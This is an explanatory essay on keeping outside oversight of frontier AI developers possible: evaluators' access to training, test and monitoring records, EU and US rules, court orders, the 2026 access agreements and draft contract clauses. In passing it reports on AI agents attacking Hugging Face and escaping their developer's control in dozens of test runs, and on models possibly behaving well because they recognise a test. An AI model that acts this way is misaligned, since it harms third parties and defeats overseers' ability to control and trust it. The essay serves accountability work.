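# Preserving Outside Oversight When an AI Developer Restricts Access to Training and Evaluation Records

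## How outside overseers know an AI system, and how they lose that knowledge

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, together with the software around it. Its developer holds nearly all the evidence about it: how the model was trained, what it did in tests, which alarms it triggered in use, and why managers decided to release it. Outsiders need that evidence to check the company's safety claims, but the company can withhold, delay, redact or delete it.

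Outside overseers are regulators, government institutes, auditors and independent evaluators. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, name several of the independent evaluators: METR, which measures how far an AI can carry out substantial tasks; Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend; and Irregular, which tests cybersecurity. Among government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. In the European Union, companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to giving independent evaluators sufficient access, information and time.

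*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found in January 2026 that outside evaluators mostly sent a model questions and read its answers, and rarely if ever received training data or even basic documentation of the training. Some companies have since given evaluators more access. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun to give METR employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the terms weaker than OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

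### What an overseer learns from each kind of record

Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty things a developer could give auditors access to, from model weights to casual conversations with staff. Outside overseers rely mostly on five groups of records.

Outside overseers learn about an AI system first from its training records. The training configuration sets out the model's architecture, the settings of the learning process and the hardware. Overseers can also use it to calculate how much computation the run took, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 FLOP a second would perform 8.64 × 10^25 in 100 days at full speed. Records of the training data help show what the model may have learned. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous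 Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of disclosure about this data. At the first, the developer lists the topics it excluded. At the second, it gives the share of material that could serve harmful as well as harmless ends and estimates how much got through the filters. At the third, evaluators get a detailed breakdown and can query the datasets under controls. The estimate of what got through the filters is useful even on its own, because it helps evaluators identify the capabilities they should test most thoroughly.

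A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, saved during training. With a series of checkpoints, an overseer can find out roughly when a capability or an unwanted behaviour appeared. With only the last one, the overseer has to guess. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it is working to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing holds regardless.

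Evaluation results are the scores a model achieved in tests. A transcript is the record of a single run: the inputs, the outputs, any use of tools and, where the developer kept it, the model's written reasoning. A model that scores zero on questions about making a pathogen may lack the knowledge or may have refused to answer, or the test software may have crashed. The score is the same in each case, but the transcripts will usually show which happened. They can also help with the harder problem of telling whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test, a worry Apollo Research raised about the low rates of deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers have sometimes offered much less than transcripts. In one evaluation, Charnock and colleagues note, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an assurance contains no data that an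 outsider could re-score.

Monitoring alerts come from software that watches a model at work and flags suspicious behaviour, so they provide evidence about real use, which tests only approximate. An overseer can learn little from the number of alerts without knowing how much of the model's use the monitor covers, the threshold at which it raises an alarm, and roughly how many real incidents it misses. For example, ten alerts in a month are more worrying from a monitor that covers a tenth of deployments than from one that covers all of them.

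The last group is the records of deployment decisions: minutes, approval emails, escalation threads and decision logs. An overseer can use them to reconstruct who knew what when the company released a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) how a reviewer follows the reasoning from test evidence to release and looks for common reasoning errors, such as treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence. The Forum concedes that these documents describe the intended design and give only limited insight into how the safeguards perform in operation. The reviewer has to go back to the alerts and logs to assess that performance.

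### Continuity of knowledge

Nuclear inspectors have long faced a version of this problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, but its inspectors cannot be in every facility all year. So they measure the material, seal the containers and leave cameras running until they return. If the seals are then intact and the recordings have no gaps, they can still rely on the earlier measurement. *Containment and surveillance*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes seals, cameras and similar devices as the technical means of maintaining "continuity of knowledge" between inspections.

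Continuity of knowledge about an AI system is an unbroken, checkable account of what happened to it, including during periods when the overseer could not look. It comes in degrees. According to *Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions*, a nuclear inspectorate's confidence depends on factors such as the time since the last measurement, the surveillance since then, the authentication of the data and what the inspectors know about how the equipment can fail. Each of these factors has a counterpart in AI.

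Suppose an evaluator tests a checkpoint on 1 March and finds that it cannot plan a cyberattack. By 1 June the developer has trained the model further, given it new tools and rewritten its standing instructions. The March finding applies in June only if the evaluator can account for each of those changes. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They also describe how evaluators with nominal access can lose track of which model they are testing, for example because a provider updates the model in the middle of an evaluation or substitutes a weaker version without notice when its servers are overloaded. Unlike a drum of uranium, a model can be copied while the original stays where it was, so an evaluator cannot tell from an unbroken record of one copy what the developer did with another.

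### How developers restrict access, and why

An access restriction is anything that keeps an overseer from records it needs. These restrictions differ most in what the overseer can recover after they end.

| Form | What it looks like | What later access can restore |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The developer closes a whole class of records. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits to METR at Anthropic. | Everything, if the developer kept the records |
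| Narrowed scope | The developer opens one part only. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. | The unexamined parts, if the developer kept them |
| Delay | Access comes late or lasts too short a time. Two evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5; the EU code treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations. | The facts, but not the chance to act on them before release |
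| Redaction | The developer blacks out passages in a document it hands over. | The passages, if the original survives |
| Deletion | The developer erases records, on purpose or in routine clearing of storage. | At best, traces in other records |
| Loss of a model version | The developer overwrites or discards the weights that evaluators tested. | Old results on paper, but no new tests of that version |

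The last row is easy to overlook because the paperwork may be complete. But the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that repeating a test may require a near-identical version of the model as well as the exact prompts and scoring rules. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to have lasting access to the same version, even after the developer has replaced it.

Developers have serious reasons to restrict access to their records, one of which is trade secrecy. A rival who learned how a company selected its training data or spent its computing power could save itself years of costly experiments. An evaluator may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design even from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. Evaluators who work for several companies can also carry know-how from one to the next without meaning to. But a company's most valuable secrets may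 also be relevant to the risks its models pose. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and developers, who described that overlap as a source of disputes and redactions.

Outside access also creates security risks. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and each additional person or machine with access to the weights gives thieves another way to get them. Hurel and colleagues sort the dangers of outside access into seven categories, including model theft, tampering and stolen credentials. Google supported their project and staff of frontier developers took part in its workshops, so the developers' concerns are probably well represented, but the dangers are real. Test transcripts can also be hazardous if they contain details about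 a pathogen or a working method for bypassing a safeguard.

A developer may also restrict access because of duties to other people. Logs of real use contain customers' conversations, which the customers did not write for an auditor to read. Legal privilege protects confidential exchanges between a company and its lawyers, but a company that shows them to an outsider may lose that protection in court.

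The Frontier Model Forum concludes that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary". Brundage and colleagues accept that some secrecy is legitimate but hold that it falls far short of explaining the current gaps in public reporting. They point out that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also distinguishes publication from restricted access. The company says it cannot publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive, so it offers evaluators deep access instead. On that view, a good reason to keep a record from the public is not necessarily a reason to keep it from an overseer.

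### Closed, destroyed and never made

Nearly all of these reasons concern who may read a record and when, so they don't justify a developer in failing to make the record or in destroying it. Privacy is a partial exception, because a company may have a duty to its customers to erase their data.

An overseer is much better off with a record it cannot access than with no record at all. If a developer withholds three months of transcripts but preserves them, the overseer's ignorance about those months may be temporary. The developer's staff also know that someone may read the transcripts later, which gives them a reason to behave as though they were being watched. Much depends on whether the overseer ever gets access, as nuclear inspectors have learned from the camera recordings that Iran began to withhold in 2021.

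If the developer never turned on logging, no later agreement can recover the transcripts. Rerunning the model cannot recover them either, because frontier models do not always respond the same way to the same input. New runs can help show what the model tends to do, but they cannot establish what it did on a particular occasion.

Destruction falls somewhere between. The contents of a destroyed record may be gone for good, but the record usually leaves traces elsewhere, such as a backup, an index entry, or an email that quotes it. An overseer who finds such traces knows at least that something is missing and can ask who removed it and under what rule. If nobody made a record in the first place, there may be no sign of a gap.

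### Three tests of a record set

If the developer hands over its records months late, the overseer must establish that they are authentic, complete and accurate. Records are authentic if they haven't been altered since someone fixed their contents, complete if nothing relevant is missing, and accurate if they described events correctly when their makers wrote them. Nuclear inspectors have long worked with the last two. The IAEA must verify the "correctness and completeness" of what states declare, according to NEI Magazine, a nuclear trade journal.

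Technology handles authenticity best, using a hash, which is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing even a single comma in the file changes the hash. Nobody can work out the file's contents from the hash.

A matching hash settles little, as an invented example shows. A developer tests whether its model can break into a protected network. It has told regulators that it will add safeguards if the model succeeds in at least 20% of runs. On 1 June it gives an outside party the hash of a file with 160 transcripts and their scores, which record 8 successes, or 5%. In September the overseer receives the file and computes its hash, which matches the one from June, so the file is authentic.

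The overseer then obtains the log of jobs on the developer's computers, which lists 200 runs of this test. Forty of them are missing from the file, perhaps because they ran on a second cluster and nobody collected them. Next the overseer reads the 160 transcripts in the file and finds that the scores were wrong from the start. The scoring program counted a success only when the model reported it in a set format, so it missed 16 real break-ins. The correct count for the file is 24 break-ins, or 15% of the 160 runs.

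Once the overseer includes the missing runs, they can say only that between 24 and 64 of the 200 runs succeeded, or 12% to 32%. The file had appeared to show that the model was safely below the 20% threshold, but this range includes the threshold, so the overseer can't tell whether the model is below it. This is true even though nobody altered the file or necessarily lied.

Each test needs different evidence. A hash from before the restriction is enough to establish authenticity. To check accuracy, the overseer needs a second way to examine the same events, such as re-scoring the transcripts or repeating the work. Completeness is usually the hardest to check because the evidence must come from outside the file, as the job log did here. Brundage and colleagues suggest such sources: accounts of all the computing power a company used, random samples from its logs, comparisons between its public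 and private documents, and protected channels through which employees can report what the company left out.

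## Securing rights to the records before access is cut

The overseer in that invented example found the forty missing runs only because it obtained the developer's job log. The developer had to set up the log, keep it until September and hand it over. To warn the public that the model may be above the 20% threshold, the overseer would also need to be free to publish.

An overseer needs four separate rights: to have the developer create records, to have the developer keep them, to see them, and to describe publicly what it saw or could not see. Having one of these rights does not guarantee the others. For example, an evaluator working in the developer's office may be able to read any transcript today but have no say over what the company deletes next month.

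The best time to secure all four rights is before any dispute, since a developer that has decided to close its records has little reason to agree to keep them open. Overseers can get them from legislation, a court or an agreement with the developer.

### European law

Under Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act, a company that places a general-purpose AI model on the European market must draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date. It must cover how the company trained and tested the model, the results of its evaluations and the computation it used. Under Article 55, developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also test the models adversarially and track, document and report serious incidents.

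Developers keep the technical documentation ready for national authorities and for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, but they do not have to publish it. A developer from outside the Union must appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy for ten years after the model's release, though possibly no outsider will read it in that time.

Under *Article 91*, as published by the European Commission, the Commission decides when to request that documentation and any additional information it needs to judge whether the company complies with the Act. It must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline. Lawyers may answer for the company, but the company remains responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading. If the answers are insufficient, or if there is a systemic risk to investigate, the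 AI Office can evaluate the model under *Article 92*. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this and request access to the model through an API (a software interface) or to its source code. The evaluation power came into force on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*.

A company that refuses risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. A company with a turnover of €20 billion, for example, could be fined up to €600 million.

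These powers are much better suited to making a developer disclose records than to making it preserve them. The Commission's right to additional information probably covers transcripts and logs, but the Commission cannot obtain a transcript that the company has already deleted in a routine clear-out. The AI Office may also begin with what the Act calls a structured dialogue before making any formal request. This can avoid a dispute, but the developer also learns which records interest the Office before being ordered to produce them. An overseer in that position should ask for a halt to deletion in its first letter. Only the Commission and the experts it appoints can use these powers, so METR cannot invoke them on its own account.

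The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models does more to ensure that records are kept. Companies sign it voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) warn that by the time a company learns of a serious incident, the relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented". Signatories therefore commit to tracking it beforehand. They also commit to giving the AI Office unredacted access to their safety framework, which sets out how they will assess and limit severe risks, within five business days of confirming it. Each update to the framework includes a version number, a date and a changelog with reasons, so the Office can see when a company has loosened one of its own thresholds.

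artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives a minimum retention period of ten years for detailed records of safety and risk management and five years for incident reports. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code*, developers must also keep earlier versions of a model's documentation for at least ten years after the model's release. These periods are long for an industry that replaces its models every few months, but the code mostly requires descriptions of evaluations and their results. A company could probably comply by keeping, for ten years, a report that gives a success rate of 5%, while discarding the 160 transcripts in which an overseer would have found the scoring error.

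### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a transparency report. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally, normally every three months. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

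A developer may redact parts of the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. No outsider has a standing right to read the redacted passages, but an investigator with a subpoena could still obtain them four years later. The duty to retain covers only what the developer wrote in those documents, so a developer whose framework contains little detail has little to keep.

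The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the tests, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in deployment plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The June wording is worth borrowing for private agreements because it sets the level of detail by whether an outsider could repeat the tests.

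Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits starting in 2028. Those auditors will depend on the records developers chose to keep in 2026 and 2027. Two California bills concern the reviewers. In their 2025 versions, SB 813 provided for private bodies, designated by the state, to certify models, and AB 1405 provided for a state register of AI auditors. A register helps the public judge who is fit to audit, but registered auditors still need a right to see the records.

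### What courts can order

A court can quickly order a company to keep records that no statute mentions. In the copyright suit that The New York Times brought against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company on 13 May 2025 to preserve all ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it. The news publishers had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might be especially likely to delete their chats, which would make the surviving logs a misleading record of how people used the product. Safety overseers have the same reason to worry about deletion, because engineers clearing storage may well delete crashed and aborted runs first, and those can be the runs in which a model did something odd.

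The order covered the consumer versions of ChatGPT and ordinary use through the API. It excluded business and university customers on the Enterprise and Edu plans, and API customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from retaining data. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to millions of people who had no part in the dispute. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. OpenAI stored the logs separately and allowed only a small legal and security team to access them.

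OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after the two sides agreed to lift it. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue preserving logs from certain accounts that the publishers had flagged. These duties did not give the publishers a right to read the logs, so they had to seek access to a sample of 20 million de-identified chats in a separate dispute. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the sample in November 2025, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

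OpenAI's privacy objection was serious, but an overseer can avoid most of it by requesting only transcripts of the company's own tests and of agents working inside the company. These contain far less private information about outsiders than customer chats do, and a hold on them would preserve most of what a safety investigation needs.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month. In the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company and its models. A subpoena compels a company to provide information but does not mean that investigators have found a violation, as Tom's Hardware's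 *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* points out. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing the information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also claims in the complaint that nobody knows the true extent of the violations because of the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". His office told the Los Angeles Times, in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive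 and transparent effort to understand the problem, had published technical and independent reports, and would keep sharing information with the Attorney General.

No court has ruled on these allegations. If the state is right about the unanswered questions, even an attorney general with a subpoena went about seven weeks without a full account. The best-known number in the case also came from OpenAI, which told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports this figure and adds that it counts self-reported cases, not confirmed cyberattacks. To learn whether the real figure is higher, the state would need evidence that OpenAI did not select.

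The suit may do more to protect the records than to raise money for the state. California seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, plus any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks injunctions, which a judge could use to require recording or outside review. Florida's attorney general has already asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight. American courts also expect a company to keep relevant evidence once it can foresee a lawsuit, so Bonta's investigation probably gave the records of the attack some protection well before he filed.

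### The access agreements of 2026

Independent evaluators cannot issue subpoenas, so they depend on access that a developer grants voluntarily and can end at any time. The government institutes in London and Washington largely depend on the same voluntary access. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before. The decision caused concern in the British government, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times.

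Anthropic's October 2026 agreement with METR gives an evaluator more access than any other agreement a developer has announced. It is part of a three-tier scheme that Reuters described. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Only METR is in the highest tier. Six of its employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

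Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories, such as the three classes of record that are closed to METR, and METR may say publicly what kind of information was redacted and whether it agrees with the redaction. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, and it compares the arrangement to the inspectors regulators station permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The METR researchers have a desk and a laptop, as bank inspectors do, but they lack the inspectors' authority, which comes from statute and prevents the bank from asking them to leave.

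OpenAI's four November agreements are narrower. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, offers access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs.

Apollo Research has the broadest task. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI assessing four claims, which Mowshowitz reproduces: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that observers could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI will show Apollo selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, evaluation results, records of interventions in training, and behaviour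 that its monitors flagged. The list does not include records of deployment decisions. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, or for security or intellectual property reasons, and it chooses which staff Apollo may speak to.

METR will look for misbehaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey of misaligned behaviour. The two have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not agreed on its scope.

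Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for examining AI systems, has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a follow-on of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results are used in release decisions. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will analyse training runs mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

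The critics focused on how far these terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI responded that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to people not on the approved list. In *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company says it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4.

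Slack matters more than it may seem to, because many of the escalation threads about a release are probably only there. The assessors' short terms are just as serious a weakness, because an assessor who leaves after six weeks immediately loses continuity of knowledge.

### Who controls what overseers publish

The right to describe findings has caused more open conflict than the other three. As late as 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what outside evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited by Reuters. Weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their "editorial independence". The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having company employees observe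 the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at the same time.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it has already worked with control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by newcomers. OpenAI said it sought only the redaction of confidential information, not approval over full texts, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, a clause whose effect depends on who defines "confidential".

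Readers can allow for a gap in a report only if the report acknowledges it. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring system in a pilot between 21 July and 11 August 2026. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators had agreed to terms that barred them from independently disclosing OpenAI's redactions, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR had better terms when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report. In that review, it tried to mark each place where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence from internal documents, written answers and interviews.

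Under Apollo's agreement, Apollo may publish what OpenAI staff say in conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. That seems a fair compromise, since it keeps rumours out of print without letting OpenAI hide a refusal. A second rule is harder to defend. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, so an employee with unwelcome news has to reveal themselves to their employer first.

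That rule came six weeks after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for METR in that investigation, wrote that managers told him he was being dismissed for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three warned that the dismissals were having a chilling effect on their former colleagues (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

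OpenAI says the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and denies dismissing them for raising safety concerns. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI's security staff examined their phones and found that some of the three had set their messages to that person to disappear. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and some of the messages that might settle the matter no longer exist.

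All three researchers later criticised the November agreements, arguing that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. Balesni recalled watching outside auditors negotiate with the company over small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why they were having those conversations when Altman had already promised employee-like access. The three have a grievance against OpenAI, but they also had first-hand knowledge of how it dealt with evaluators.

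Whoever is right about the dismissals, an OpenAI employee who knows of a missing record now has reason to hesitate before telling an evaluator. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks when they report a serious danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company. Its list of recipients does not include private evaluators such as METR.

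### Where each instrument falls short

The table sets the main instruments against the four rights. "None reported" means that published accounts of an agreement mention no such term.

| Instrument | Made | Kept | Shown | Described in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation, serious incidents | Ten years, by the EU representative of a foreign developer | To the Commission, on request | No right for independent evaluators |
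| EU code of practice | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports | Five or ten years | Framework to the AI Office, unredacted | Summaries by the developer, in some cases |
| California SB 53 | Framework, transparency reports, risk assessments | Unredacted text, five years | Risk summaries and incidents, to the state | By the developer, which must explain redactions |
| ChatGPT log order, 2025 | No new records | Logs due for deletion, May to September 2025 | Only through a later order | No |
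| California subpoena, 2026 | No new records | Indirectly, through the duty to keep evidence | To the state | Through court filings |
| Anthropic and METR | None reported | None reported | Broad, with three exclusions | Yes; METR may dispute redactions |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | None reported | None reported | Selected records, for four months | Two reports, with limits on staff remarks |
| OpenAI and Transluce | None reported | None reported | Selected tests, for six weeks | Nothing on internal-only models |

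Legislators have mostly required developers to make and keep summaries. Evaluators have negotiated for access to the underlying records and for freedom to publish. Hardly anyone has required developers to keep the underlying records, and evaluators may not notice this gap while they can still see the files.

### Clauses that survive a restriction

A routine deletion schedule can destroy records during a dispute even if nobody intends to hide them. Suppose a developer automatically deletes its transcripts after 90 days. It suspends an evaluator's access on 1 March and restores it on 1 September, when the two sides settle their dispute. The evaluator returns to find transcripts only from 3 June onwards. Those from the first 94 days of the suspension are gone, as are the 90 days of transcripts that were on file when it began.

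More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR has proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access. These terms would improve a working arrangement, but an agreement also has to specify what happens when the arrangement stops working. The five clauses below, whose wording is illustrative, would cover most of that.

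1. Notice: "The developer will give written notice of any restriction before it takes effect, or within 24 hours in an emergency, stating which records it covers and why."
2. No deletion: "From the moment of notice, the developer will suspend all deletion of the listed records, including automatic deletion."
3. Continued recording: "The developer will go on making the listed records in the same form and at the same level of detail as before."
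4. Review: "The restriction will lapse after 30 days unless the developer renews it in writing, with reasons."
5. Reporting: "The evaluator may state publicly, at any time, that a restriction exists, when it began and which kinds of record it covers."

The notice has to list the records, because a company whose notice says only "certain sensitive materials" can later dispute which records it had promised to preserve. The emergency exception exists because a developer that discovers a theft of model weights may need to cut off every outside account within minutes.

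The ban on deletion should continue after the agreement ends. Otherwise a developer could escape it by letting a four-month engagement run out. The ban also needs an exception for customer data the developer is legally required to erase, and the developer should record each erasure so that the evaluator can later distinguish lawful gaps in the records from unexplained ones. Storage costs money, so the list of records to be kept should be short enough that the developer can afford to keep everything on it.

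Without the third clause, a developer could keep every old transcript and quietly turn off logging for new ones. The words "in the same form" also prevent the developer from replacing full transcripts with daily summaries. The developer keeps the new records to itself during the restriction, and a separate arrangement can settle when the evaluator may open them.

The choice of thirty days is a matter of judgement, but a temporary restriction needs some deadline so that it can't become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. At the deadline, a named person at the company has to decide again and sign a statement of the reasons, which also creates a record.

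Developers will probably resist the reporting clause most, although it lets the evaluator disclose only the kind of record withheld, not its contents. Anthropic has already accepted that METR may publicly contest redactions, and OpenAI has accepted that Apollo may disclose a refusal to attest. The clause extends the same principle to entire classes of missing records. An evaluator who fears pressure to keep quiet can also publish a dated statement on the first of each month that no restriction is in force, and omit it if a restriction begins. Readers who notice the omission can infer that access may have been restricted.

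## Choosing which records to keep and making later changes detectable

Most of those clauses apply to "the listed records", so the overseer and the developer have to write the list before they sign. If the list is poor, the developer can keep everything on it and still be unable to answer the overseer's questions a year later.

### From questions to records

The list should start from the questions the overseer expects to ask. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, borrows a method from professional auditing. Before looking at any evidence, the auditor specifies the exact claim, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes each record, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

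In Zhao's invented example, a firm uses an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, to send documents by email. The firm claims that "a person approves every external email", but does not say whether a click in the agent's chat window counts as approval. Zhao narrows the claim to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Before each email was sent, a signed-in person must have approved a permission that specified the recipient and the attachment's hash. The firm now knows it needs three logs, from the agent, the mail gateway, and the server that issues permissions.

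The wording of the claim also determines how much detail each entry needs. Zhao notes that a draft internet standard from September 2026 sets seven minimum fields for agents' audit records. These fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient, so nobody could use a log with only those fields to check where the March emails went.

The table applies the same method to a frontier developer. Many of the records in it also appear in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), which lists the evidence auditors would need at each stage of a model's life. The last column lists places where an overseer might find a second account of the same events.

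| Question | Minimum record | Possible second account |
|---|---|---|
| What did the developer train, and when? | Training configuration, code and its change history, start and end of each run, hashes of checkpoints | Log of jobs on the chips, cloud bills |
| What data did it use? | List of datasets with sources and hashes, filter rules, amount each filter removed | Licences, suppliers' invoices |
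| What did tests show? | The eight items listed below | An outside evaluator's own copy |
| What did the model do inside the company? | Transcripts of agent runs, monitoring alerts, the monitor's settings and coverage | Network and email gateways |
| Which version did users get? | Hash of the weights, standing instructions, tools, safeguards, date of each change | Hash of the version evaluators tested |
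| Who approved the release, and what did they know? | Minutes, approvals, objections, the test report they had in front of them | Emails, message threads |

Test results need the most detail, because small changes in method can change a score. For each evaluation, the developer should record:

- the model version, including a hash of the weights and the standing instructions;
- the prompts, word for word;
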